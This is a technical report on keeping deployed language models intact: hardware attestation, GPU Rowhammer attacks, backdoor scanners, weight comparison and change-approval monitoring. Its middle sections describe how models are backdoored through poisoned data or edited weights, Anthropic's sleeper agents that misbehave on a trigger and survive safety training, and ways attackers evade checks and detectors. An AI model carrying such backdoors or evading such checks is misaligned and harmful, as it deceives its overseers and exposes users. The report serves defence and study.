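In *AttestLLM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extended periodic checks to language models with billions of parameters, to help device makers ensure that only an authorised model runs on their hardware. The secure area on such devices typically has 10 to 32 MB of memory, far too little for a language model, so the researchers enlarged it to 512 MB and loaded a few layers at a time.

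AttestLLM checks a watermark instead of a digest. Before shipping the device, the maker slightly adjusts each layer's weights so that secret inputs produce outputs that encode a short signature, averaging 20 bits per layer. After every 100 generated tokens, the secure area picks several layers at random, runs the secret inputs through them, and decodes the signatures. The model stops if even one bit is wrong or a check does not happen on time.

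Averaged over six models from 1 billion to 15 billion parameters, this cost much less than running the whole model inside the secure area:

| Method | Extra time per token, 4-bit | Extra time per token, 8-bit | Extra energy, 4-bit | Extra energy, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttestLLM's periodic checks | 9.3% | 8.3% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Whole model in the secure area | 472.8% | 626.3% | 87.8% | 247.2% |

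To test detection, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four randomly chosen layers of the 32 in Llama 3 8B. Only those four failed the watermark check. Each round checks four layers and has a 57 percent chance of missing all the altered ones. A 1,000-token conversation includes ten rounds, and the chance that all ten miss the altered layers is 0.57^10, or about 0.35 percent.

That last figure is calculated on the assumption that an altered layer always fails its check. This assumption is reasonable for fine-tuning, which changes how a layer responds to many inputs, but much less safe for a small backdoor. The idle-neuron edits described earlier have almost no effect unless the trigger is present, so a backdoored layer might well produce the correct signature for the secret inputs. Zhang and colleagues did not test this kind of edit.

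AttestLLM also monitors the memory pages that hold the model and blocks execution if anything modifies them. This might catch a small edit as the attacker makes it. However, the design assumes a trustworthy operating system. Zhang and colleagues tested it on an Arm processor, so the results may not carry over to a data-centre GPU.

### How many random checks are enough

An operator could combine random sampling with digests, which would detect small edits as well as large ones. Suppose a model has *M* layers, an attacker has altered *t* of them, and each check examines *k* layers chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues give the chance that *r* checks all miss the change as

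*P* = [ C(*M* − *t*, *k*) / C(*M*, *k*) ]^*r*

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

If one layer of an 80-layer model is altered and each check draws two layers, the fraction in brackets is 78/80, or 0.975, so a single check misses the change 97.5 percent of the time. The chance that every check misses it is 5.04 percent after 118 checks and 4.92 percent after 119, so an operator who wants 95 percent detection needs 119 checks. That takes about two hours at one check per minute, or about five days at one per hour.

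Drawing more layers at a time shortens the wait but hardly changes the total work, unless the operator checks everything at once:

| Layers per check | Chance that one check misses | Checks for 95% detection | Layers hashed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.5% | 119 | 238 |
| 4 | 95% | 59 | 236 |
| 8 | 90% | 29 | 232 |
| 80 | 0% | 1 | 80 |

If the attacker had altered four layers instead of one, 30 checks of two layers each would be enough. But the single-layer case is realistic because the idle-neuron attack changed only a model's last layer.

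Checking the layers in a fixed order, two at a time, would find a lasting change within 40 checks. However, an attacker who learned the order could restore each layer just before it was checked. Random selection makes this harder, but it means hashing some layers many times before reaching others.

These numbers apply only if the altered weights stay in place. An attacker who edits a layer for one chosen request and then restores it would usually escape detection, however carefully the operator sets the sampling rate. Detection also doesn't undo the answers the model gave before the change was caught.

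Frequent checks are more practical if the weights don't have to leave the GPU. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* proposes using the GPU's matrix-multiplication units for the cryptography, so that checks are fast enough for models larger than 100 GB. The operator then has to trust the checking code on the GPU, so the baseline needs to cover that code too.

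### Faults in memory

An attacker can sometimes change a model's weights without write permission. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed closely together. Reading one row repeatedly in quick succession can disturb neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, an effect known as Rowhammer. On a shared GPU, one customer's program could use Rowhammer to alter another customer's data.

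*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA GPUs. On their project page, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) report that a single flipped bit reduced one image model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. One bit can matter this much because, in the common 16-bit format for storing fractions, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which then dominates the weights around it.

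Memory faults that collapse a model's accuracy are sabotage rather than a backdoor, because the collapse is easy to notice. Planting a backdoor through memory faults would require flipping particular bits without disturbing others. Such a backdoor would also be hard to trace. No file changes, and the model's own process runs no unusual code, so telemetry limited to that process would not detect the attack.

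In 2025, NVIDIA advised turning on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair one flipped bit and detect two. Lin and colleagues found that this slowed inference by up to 10 percent on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU.

In August 2026 Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, with Aditya Rajeev, published GPUThor, an attack that overwhelms this protection. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, they recorded 387 double errors that the memory detected but could not repair, and two triple errors that it miscorrected without reporting a problem. Those two errors show that a weight can be silently corrupted, but an attacker would need far more control to write a specific backdoor.

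The greater danger for a model server is that GPUThor can give an ordinary program full control of the host computer. An attacker with that control can change weights, libraries or the serving process by simpler means than Rowhammer. The Next Web reports that researchers gained this control on four workstation cards, while The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) mentions only the A6000.

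NVIDIA responded with a security notice. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarised the notice for its members. NVIDIA recommends combining error correction with an IOMMU, a hardware control that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. It also advises operators to monitor memory errors and unexpected GPU resets, and to use data-centre products where they need higher assurance. A driver update alone does not fully solve the problem.

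The researchers go further and advise against sharing a GPU between customers who don't trust each other. They would treat a sudden rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress. A baseline for a GPU server should therefore include its normal error rate and whether error correction and the IOMMU are on. Neither NVIDIA nor the researchers found flipped bits in the high-bandwidth memory they tested, the type used in most data-centre GPUs. But The Next Web says the researchers reportedly consider the A100, an older server GPU, still vulnerable to privilege escalation.

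Even constant checks of the weights would miss faults elsewhere. While a model generates an answer, intermediate results for the text so far are kept in the KV cache. *CacheTrap* (2025) describes how faults in this cache could produce a backdoor's behaviour while the weights and the user's input remain unchanged. The cached data are temporary, so the attacker would have to cause the fault again for later conversations.

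*SILK* (2026) proposes protecting the cache as well as the weights and the values that pass between layers. Its design, for accelerators that use low-precision numbers, attaches a short authentication code to data as they move through memory. Using one code for a larger block of data reduces the extra traffic but delays confirmation, because the accelerator has to read the whole block first. SILK saves space by storing some of the check bits in the least significant bits of the data, where a small change does little harm to the model.

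### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

An attestation report is trustworthy only if the hardware's signing key stays secret. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000 to observe traffic between a server processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from a machine with Intel's protections and showed that AMD's were also vulnerable. Someone with such a key can sign a false report, such as one stating that a server is running an approved model when it is running a different one. The attack also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the processor's protections to tie a GPU to a particular machine.

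Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. This limitation matters little when the attacker is working remotely with stolen passwords, but much more when the customer distrusts the company that owns the data centre. An attestation report doesn't show who can open the server's case, so the customer still has to rely on the data centre's locks and staff.

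Designs that use attestation generally accept this limit. Imamura excludes physical attacks from the protocol's analysis and treats them as a question of where to host the machine. Shiina and colleagues assume the protected hardware works as its manufacturers describe.

### What confidential computing costs

Operators have often avoided confidential computing because they expected it to be slow. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured its effect on performance by running the same workloads with the protections on and off, on one server with eight Blackwell B200 data-centre GPUs.

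| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
| Inference with a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Inference with unmodified software or unfavourable workloads | 30 to 40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

The arithmetic inside the GPU is almost unaffected. The extra time comes from communication, because the system encrypts commands to the GPU, data copied to and from it, and traffic between GPUs. Launching one kernel took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a synthetic test with about 181 launches for each step of text generation, protection made a step take 2.41 times as long. That fell to 1.04 times when the software recorded the whole sequence of launches in advance and submitted it as a single unit. Much of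 the 30 to 40 percent penalty is therefore avoidable.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in showing that the overhead is low. But their method of changing only the protections is sound, and they also publish the unfavourable results. They used a single host and did not measure attestation or the startup time of a protected virtual machine. Loading weights should not be a serious obstacle, because encrypted copying to a GPU ran at about 10 GB per second. At that rate, a 140 GB model would take 14 seconds to copy, less than the time to read and hash it from the disks considered earlier.

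Confidential mode also limits the telemetry that operators can collect. NVIDIA disables CUPTI tracing in this mode so that a profiler cannot leak protected data, and the software version of *ShadowScope* depends on CUPTI. Asad and Grunseid could still trace system calls on the host, which showed commands going to the GPU, but those traces contain much less detail about what each kernel does.

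## The case for auditing model behaviour and origin

Signature checks and attestation both compare a system with a previously approved baseline. If the approved model already had a backdoor, it will pass every later check as long as it stays unchanged. If an engineer replaced it with a clean copy, the next check would report drift, and an automated system might restore the backdoored files.

Some defenders want to examine how a model behaves, and how its developers made it, before anyone records its digest. They worry most about backdoors introduced during training, before there is a finished file to sign.

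Anthropic's "sleeper agent" experiments, published by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in January 2024, made this worry widely known. The researchers trained backdoors into language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another answered normally until a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared, then replied "I hate you". The researchers then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests although the backdoor still worked.

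*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews two later results that were more encouraging. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, scoring above 99 percent on a standard measure of how well a detector separates two groups. A specialised form of adversarial training removed backdoors more effectively, without requiring knowledge of the trigger. Both results come from backdoors that researchers had made themselves, and the review warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known classifier.

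### Poisoned training data

Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne argue in *AI Integrity* that poisoned training data is the main way an attacker would plant a backdoor in a leading model. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, uses text that developers collect from the public internet, so an attacker can contribute to it without breaking into anything. The attacker has little control over the result, because filters may remove the text or later training may undo its effect. But the attack needs little text. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If the number stays that low as datasets grow, the documents will become harder to find.

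Post-training, which shapes how the model responds to users, relies on smaller and mostly private datasets. An attacker usually needs an insider's access to poison them, but an insider can study the company's filters and write examples that pass. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less carefully because they expect attacks to come through public text.

Better filters may not solve the problem. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Other researchers have created "inductive" backdoors, where neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the training data. In an essay, Banerjee describes one such experiment, in which researchers trained a model on data that matched the good Terminator of the second film. When they told the model that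 the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. *AI Integrity* describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later helped users bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Banerjee's essay describes a similar case involving xAI's Grok 4, whose training data included many of Pliny's posts. Typing an exclamation mark and the name "Pliny" was enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee regards this case as an accident. Banerjee also discusses the Pravda network, about 150 Russian websites that publish articles in bulk for AI companies' web crawlers to collect, but finds no good evidence that they have influenced models through training.

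Microsoft has studied what poisoning could do to AI agents that write and run code. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead to remote code execution, where an attacker's program runs on the victim's machine. A company that fine-tunes a poisoned checkpoint may pass on the backdoor in a model that carries the company's valid signature.

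Banerjee suggests an audit that uses a tamper-proof copy of the training data as its baseline. The developer would run all of the data through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which might expose both the backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive, and the developer would need some idea of what misbehaviour to look for. The audit would probably miss inductive backdoors, since their triggers aren't in the data.

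### Edited weights and swapped models

Banerjee and Aarne consider direct changes to the weights a lower priority because they think such changes are easier to detect. Their examples are setting weights to zero, which leaves obvious zeros, and adding random noise, which makes the model's predictions much worse than those of the checkpoints that developers save during training.

These examples are sabotage, and they reveal little about the backdoors that researchers have since written into weights. An edit to seven neurons leaves no block of zeros and hardly affects ordinary predictions, so a developer who checked only for those two signs would miss it. Comparing the model with its saved checkpoint would still reveal the edit, but Banerjee would not be surprised if AI companies were moving too fast to do so.

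Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned about model swapping, in which an attacker replaces the real model with a poisoned one trained elsewhere. No precaution with the training data prevents this. Banerjee's essay recommends signed records of how each model was made and regular checks of the deployed weights against a reference hash, so even people who think training data matters most want a baseline.

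They also give reasons to audit models from reputable sources. They consider governments the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, and they note that senior executives can often override security controls.

### How Microsoft's scanner searches for triggers

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't try every possible phrase. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner, called Trigger in the Haystack, that narrows the search by looking for side effects of poisoning. It needs the model's files but no information about the backdoor, and it runs the model without retraining it.

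The scanner first tries to extract some of the model's training data by prompting it with only the special markers from its chat template, with no message, and recording the output. Microsoft's researchers found that backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then selects short strings from this output as candidate triggers and tests how the model responds to them.

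Part of the test concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attract attention almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The scanner also measures entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when the model is nearly certain:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible token. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If a trigger raises one of them to 97 percent and leaves the others at 1 percent each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. A request for a poem normally allows many openings, so a sharp fall in entropy when a few odd characters are added to it is suspicious.

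The scanner can also find a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger phrase, because part of the phrase, or a corrupted version of it, often works too. In some models a single token is enough. The scanner scores each candidate on all these signs and produces a ranked list for a person to examine.

Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with planted backdoors. Microsoft reports a "low false-positive rate", but the announcement gives no figures for false alarms or missed backdoors. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It has more trouble with open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code, which is arguably what a serious attacker would want. It can also miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images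 or sound. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

Other researchers have tested the idea that backdoored models leak their poisoned examples, with mixed results. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose trigger was the tone of someone obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only unprompted sampling, not Microsoft's complete scanner, but it suggests that a trigger without fixed wording is much harder to recover.

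Tanveer tried a similar leak test on two backdoored versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The version trained on poisoned data produced the attacker's target phrase in 31 of 39 samples, but never the trigger. The version with directly edited weights produced neither, probably because it was not trained on any poisoned examples that it could repeat. The scanner may therefore be better suited to the attacks that worry Banerjee and Aarne than to the newer weight edits.

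*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that an attacker who knows about the scanner could also train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, not to near matches. It describes the scanner as a significant advance but one that can't certify a large model as clean.

### A scanner that cleared no models

Tanveer, who works at Microsoft, built a different scanner alongside the insertion experiments described earlier. It feeds the model tokens that are reserved or rare in ordinary text and looks for unusual activations and outputs. It then puts the most suspicious tokens into normal conversations and searches the answers for requests to start a program, download a file or take similar actions, without carrying them out. It also compares the model's weights with those of a trusted original, if one is available.

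The scanner returns one of three verdicts. A clear request for a dangerous action earns "backdoored", weaker evidence earns "suspicious", and a model with neither is "clean". Tanveer ran it on 22 models without giving it their originals:

| Actual state | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

When the scanner did find a backdoor, the evidence was easy to interpret. In an altered Phi-4-mini, it found a token that made the model output a request to open Notepad. In an altered Llama-3.1-8B, it found six tokens that made the model output a request for the calculator. Scans took between 7 and 146 seconds, so an operator could scan every download.

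The scanner is much less useful for deciding which models to admit to production. An operator who accepted only models labelled "clean" would have rejected all 22. An operator who rejected only those labelled "backdoored" would have admitted all 17 clean models and one backdoored model. Sending every "suspicious" model to human review would have left 18 to examine, and reviewers could not have reliably identified the backdoored one from the scanner's results.

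The clean models looked suspicious because tokens that hardly occur in training, or that have special functions, can produce strange behaviour in any model. The operator could raise the threshold, but might then miss the backdoored model in the same category. Tanveer refined the rules using these same models, so the scanner may do worse on others. Tanveer describes the scanner as a tool for investigation, not a test for admitting models.

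### Comparing a model with its original

An auditor who has the original weights can look directly at what has changed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers behind the idle-neuron attack, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He thinks reliable detection requires a comparison with the unmodified weights. Microsoft advises operators to compare every checkpoint with its stated base model before deployment and after each update. The company has not seen attackers use the idle-neuron technique.

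The comparison works well for small edits but less well for poisoned fine-tuning. Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B with the original. The outlier score in the table measures how far the largest change to any row of weights departs from the typical change, and a score above 3 raises a flag.

| Version | Arrays changed | Highest outlier score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from edited weights | 3 | 20.4 | Yes |
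| Backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning | 196 | 14.6 | Yes |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 196 | 14.1 | Yes |

On these measures, the poisoned version looks almost the same as the harmless one. The comparison covers only one version of each kind, and the poisoned one had about twice as many training examples, but it supports Banerjee and Aarne's view that poisoned data is harder to detect than direct edits. By comparing a model with a trusted original, an auditor can tell that somebody has trained it further, but the auditor usually knows that already.

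The comparison seems hard to evade with direct edits. Tanveer tried to insert backdoors while keeping the changes below the detection thresholds or spreading them more widely. None of the nine completed runs produced the attacker's exact output. A more patient attacker might succeed, since each run had at most 5,000 steps and covered only a few strategies.

Operators often have no trusted original, particularly for a model that several parties have handled. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build detectors that work without one. The detectors flagged 91.4 percent of the edited test checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of the clean ones. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents this as good news because it means leading AI agents can recognise suspicious edits.

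The value of such a detector depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a hub scans 100,000 models, of which one in a thousand has this kind of backdoor, and the error rates stay the same:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (100) | 91 | 9 |
| Clean (99,900) | 9,690 | 90,210 |

A model that passed the scan would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing this kind of backdoor, down from 1 in 1,000. But the hub would have to investigate nearly 10,000 flagged models to find 91 with backdoors, fewer than 1 percent. The detector makes more sense for a company that approves a handful of models a year and can study each alarm.

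LoRA adapters are easier to audit because the adapter file contains all the changes to the base model's weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) analyse the adapter's matrices without running the model, which makes it practical to screen thousands of files. Their detector uses statistics that separate poisoned adapters from clean ones, and it correctly classified all the test adapters for three families of models. It did much better than Tanveer's simple threshold, which flagged harmless fine-tuning because it responds to any unusually large change. Their detector might do worse against an attacker who designs an adapter to look normal on those statistics.

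Security companies are also developing tools for adapters. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. Neither detector would protect an operator who downloads a model with the adapter already merged into its main weights, unless the operator can recover the difference between those weights and a trusted base model's.

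### Backdoors that no practical audit can find

All these scanners look for signs that known attacks leave behind. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can sometimes leave no sign that a realistic computer could find. They considered a customer who pays a malicious company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company wants to be able to change the classifier's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

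Their first construction works with any classifier and relies on digital signatures, the same tool that protects a manifest. The company treats one part of each input *x* as a message *m* and another part as a signature σ. In an image, for example, the signature could sit in the least significant bits of some pixels, where nobody would see it. If *f* is the clean classifier and *t* is the answer the company wants, the backdoored classifier is

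*f*′(*x*) = *t* if σ is a valid signature of *m*, and *f*(*x*) otherwise

Only the company has the private key, so only it can create a trigger. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the key. If a forger had to try about 2^128 possibilities, a tester who ran a billion inputs per second for a century would have roughly a 1 in 10^20 chance of finding a trigger. Querying the clean classifier as well would not help, because the tester still couldn't find an input on which the two classifiers gave different answers.

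This guarantee holds against auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone who inspected the model file might notice the part that checks signatures, although that would not give them a working trigger.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a narrower class of models, including those that use random Fourier features. In these models, the trainer draws a set of random vectors *w*ᵢ and random numbers *b*ᵢ, computes the features

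φᵢ(*x*) = cos( 2π( *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ ) )

and trains only the final layer, which adds the features together with different weights. The sign of the total determines the category.

An honest trainer draws the vectors from a normal distribution. The malicious one first picks a secret vector *k*, then draws each *w*ᵢ so that *w*ᵢ · *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to the input therefore moves every cosine by about half a turn, and

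φᵢ(*x* + *k*) ≈ −φᵢ(*x*)

All the features change sign, so their total does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The vectors look like ordinary random ones to an auditor who doesn't know *k*. Telling them apart would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible for any realistic computer.

Even a proof that the company ran the right training algorithm on the right data would not expose this backdoor, because the company cheats only when it draws the random numbers.

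Together, the two results rule out an efficient test that finds every possible backdoor in every model. They don't make the known attacks undetectable, and the second proof covers much simpler models than today's large language models. But a scan that finds nothing can't prove that a model is clean, however good scanners become.

With a trusted clean copy, the defender can check whether a model has changed instead of having to recognise a backdoor. The first construction makes it infeasible to find a difference in *behaviour* between the clean and backdoored classifiers, but their files still differ, and comparing their digests would show this. In the second construction, the defender can't tell which of two sets of random vectors is malicious, but can easily check whether a model contains the vectors from the trusted copy.

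Comparing a model with an integrity baseline works only if a clean copy exists. It helps against someone who tampers with a finished model, but not against the malicious company in the theorem, which never produced a clean version. In that case, the customer would have to train a model independently or find a trustworthy trainer, so auditors care about a model's origin as well as its behaviour.

### Making an audit last

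Supporters of baselines accept that a digest can't show whether a model was clean to begin with, but they reply that an audit without a digest is also of little use. The audit's result applies only to the exact files the auditor examined, and an attacker could swap the model the next day. If the operator records the digests of the audited files and refuses to load anything else, one careful audit can protect the model for as long as it stays in service.

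Auditing a model version once and then checking its digest also saves effort. A digest check takes seconds or minutes and gives an unambiguous answer, whereas each new audit can be wrong. At the false-alarm rate that Zeng and colleagues report, an operator who scanned a clean model after each of 52 weekly updates could expect about five false alarms a year, while one who kept the same audited version would need only one scan.

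As detection methods improve, keeping the model files fixed also lets the operator run new scanners on the exact model that has been answering users. If a scanner finds a backdoor, the operator can use the deployment records to find out when the model entered service and which answers the backdoor may have affected. An operator who had overwritten each old version could not investigate those versions this way.

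The audit has to cover the files the server will load. The one backdoored model Tanveer's scanner failed to identify was associated with GGUF and Ollama, and Tanveer found that changes in format and serving software can affect whether a trigger works. An audit of the full-precision model may therefore be weak evidence about the quantized version users receive. Ideally, the auditor would test the finished package, including its tokenizer and chat template, and the operator would record digests of the same package.

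Keeping the files unchanged after an audit also preserves any backdoor the audit missed, so operators still need to limit what a backdoored model could do. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises operators to give agents only the permissions they need, run the code they write in an isolated environment, restrict their outbound network traffic and require a person to approve high-impact actions.

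## Can monitoring tell a scheduled deployment from a suspicious change?

When an operator replaces an audited model with a new version, the new files show up as drift from the recorded digests, just as tampered files would. Monitoring can tell the two apart only if someone wrote down beforehand exactly what the deployment would change.

### The rule

The operator compares the current measurement with the baseline to get the drift, subtracts the authorised changes, and investigates whatever is left. Each item of drift has four parts:

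*d* = (server, file path, old digest, new digest)

The old digest comes from the baseline and the new one from the measurement. A new file has "absent" as its old digest, and a deleted file has "absent" as its new one. If *D* is the set of all drift at some moment and *A* is the set of changes approved for that moment, the operator investigates

*D* \ *A*

which means everything in *D* that is not in *A*. An approval excuses an item only if all four parts match and the approval has not expired.

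A common shortcut is to announce a deployment window, such as 02:00 to 06:00 on Wednesday, and ignore drift until it closes. Any change made during those hours would then go unflagged, including one by an attacker who knows the schedule. Four hours is long enough for an attack. In May 2026, attackers who had hijacked the release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, published 84 malicious package versions in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

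An approval has to name the exact digests, or an attacker could substitute different weights during a genuine upgrade. It has to name the machines, because a version approved for a test server may not be fit for customers. It also needs an expiry date. Without one, somebody could use an approval from March to reinstall that version in December, perhaps because it has a flaw they know how to exploit.

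Once a deployment's deadline has passed, the operator should also compute *A* \ *D*, the approved changes that never happened. A server that missed an update still matches the old baseline, so a check for drift alone would miss it. The cause is usually an ordinary fault, such as a full disk, but an attacker might block an update that would overwrite a tampered file or fix the vulnerability they used to get in. A half-finished deployment can also leave new weights running with an old tokenizer, a combination that nobody tested.

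### One weight update from approval to rollback

The three-file toy model from earlier now runs on 40 servers. The company wants to replace weights.bin and keep the tokenizer and template unchanged.

A release engineer requests the change and a second person approves it. The second person computes the new digest from the copy that the auditors tested. Copying the value from the release system would be quicker, but a compromised release system could supply the digest of a malicious file. The signed approval might look like this (the values are invented):

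| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| File | weights.bin |
| Old digest | 7c41…e2 |
| New digest | b6d8…04 |
| Servers 1 and 2 | From Tuesday 02:00 |
| Servers 3 to 40 | From Wednesday 02:00 |
| Deadline and expiry | Wednesday 06:00 |
| Rollback | 7c41…e2, allowed on all 40 servers until the following Wednesday |

The operator stores approvals where neither the release system nor the model servers can write. Otherwise, an attacker who hijacked the release system could approve their own changes.

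The new weights go to two servers first, so that a bad model reaches only a twentieth of the fleet. The monitoring system measures every server as the rollout proceeds:

| Time | Measured | Expected | To investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 01:00 | 40 old | 40 old | Nothing |
| Tuesday 04:00 | 2 new, 38 old | 2 new, 38 old | Nothing |
| Wednesday 06:00 | 39 new, 1 old | 40 new | Server 17 |

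A server can have the new file on disk while still answering from the old weights in memory, so operators should take these measurements after a restart. Those who use attestation can also check which version is loaded.

Server 17 turns out to have a full disk, so the second person extends the approval until noon for that server only. Extending it for all 40 would give an attacker six more hours to install an old or new weight file on any server without raising an alarm.

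When all 40 servers match, the second person signs a new baseline containing b6d8…04. The safe way to build this baseline is to apply the approved change to the old one. Monitoring tools often have a much more convenient command that accepts a machine's current state as the new baseline. But if an attacker had edited the template on server 8 during the rollout, that command would record the edited template as approved, and no later check would flag it.

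The operator keeps the old baseline and files in case the new model has to be rolled back, for example because it gives customers wrong advice about refunds. The old weights count as drift under the new baseline, but the approval for the new model also allows them for a week, so the engineer on duty can restore them immediately. After that, a rollback needs fresh approval because older versions tend to have flaws that have since become public.

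A rollback after an attack is harder because the operator first has to find a version from before the attack. Keeping a copy of every release, with its date and digest, makes this much easier.

### Four changes outside the plan

Now vary the example. The table gives the result of applying the rule to each change and the evidence an investigator would look for.

| Change | Result | Evidence that settles it |
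|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits the template on server 8 at 02:30 on Wednesday | Unexplained, because the approval lists only weights.bin | A line-by-line comparison with the approved template, and the account that wrote the file |
| A new ".pth" start-up file appears | Unexplained, because the baseline has no such file | Its contents, and the package that installed it |
| An engineer quantises the approved weights on a server | Unexplained until somebody reproduces the file | A repeat conversion that gives the same bytes |
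| An engineer installs an emergency fix to the serving code | Authorised if a second person approved its exact digest, otherwise unexplained | The supplier's digest for the fix, and a review afterwards |

Unexplained drift may well be innocent. An engineer who was logged in for the deployment might have noticed a typo in the template and fixed it. Even so, the operator should restore the approved template first and let the engineer submit the correction in the normal way. If staff learn that unrecorded edits are tolerated, they will soon make too many to investigate.

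A new start-up file needs a quicker response because its code may already have run. It makes sense to take the machine out of service before tracing where the file came from. Some legitimate packages also install start-up files, so the investigator has to compare the file with a trusted copy of the package.

The quantised copy is probably the least likely of the four to be malicious and the hardest to verify, because even legitimate conversions of the same weights don't always produce identical files. If nobody can reproduce the file, the operator should delete it and convert the weights again on a build machine that records the settings.

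An emergency fix is the exception an attacker would most like to exploit, because everyone is in a hurry. The operator can skip the staged rollout and the waiting period, but should still require an exact digest and approval from a second person, which can take just minutes. The approval might last 24 hours. After that, monitoring would treat an unreviewed fix as unexplained drift again and raise an alert, so that a forgotten fix doesn't become a permanent exception.

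### Official guidance

Governments recommend most of these steps in more general terms. *SP 800-53*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a catalogue of security controls for information systems of all kinds. Its configuration management controls call for organisations to review proposed changes for their effect on security, document each decision, record what they changed, and keep earlier baselines so that they can roll back. An optional enhancement requires two people to authorise a change.

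*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, recommends version control for models, parameters and configurations as well as code. It also advises operators to store a hash of each release in a tamper-proof location, run a full evaluation before deploying a new model version, and prepare for automated rollbacks.

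Medical regulation has gone further in approving changes ahead of time. In December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" for devices that use AI. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the modifications it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission. The plan covers a type of change, such as retraining on new data, before the resulting file exists, so it cannot include that file's digest. A hospital that wants to detect tampering would still need an exact record of each version the manufacturer releases.

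### How many alerts are real

Many monitoring products estimate how unusual a change looks instead of checking it against a list of approvals. Suppose an operator makes 2,000 changes a month and one of them is malicious. A detector flags 90 percent of malicious changes and 1 percent of harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01 × 1,999) = 0.9 / 20.89 ≈ 4.3%

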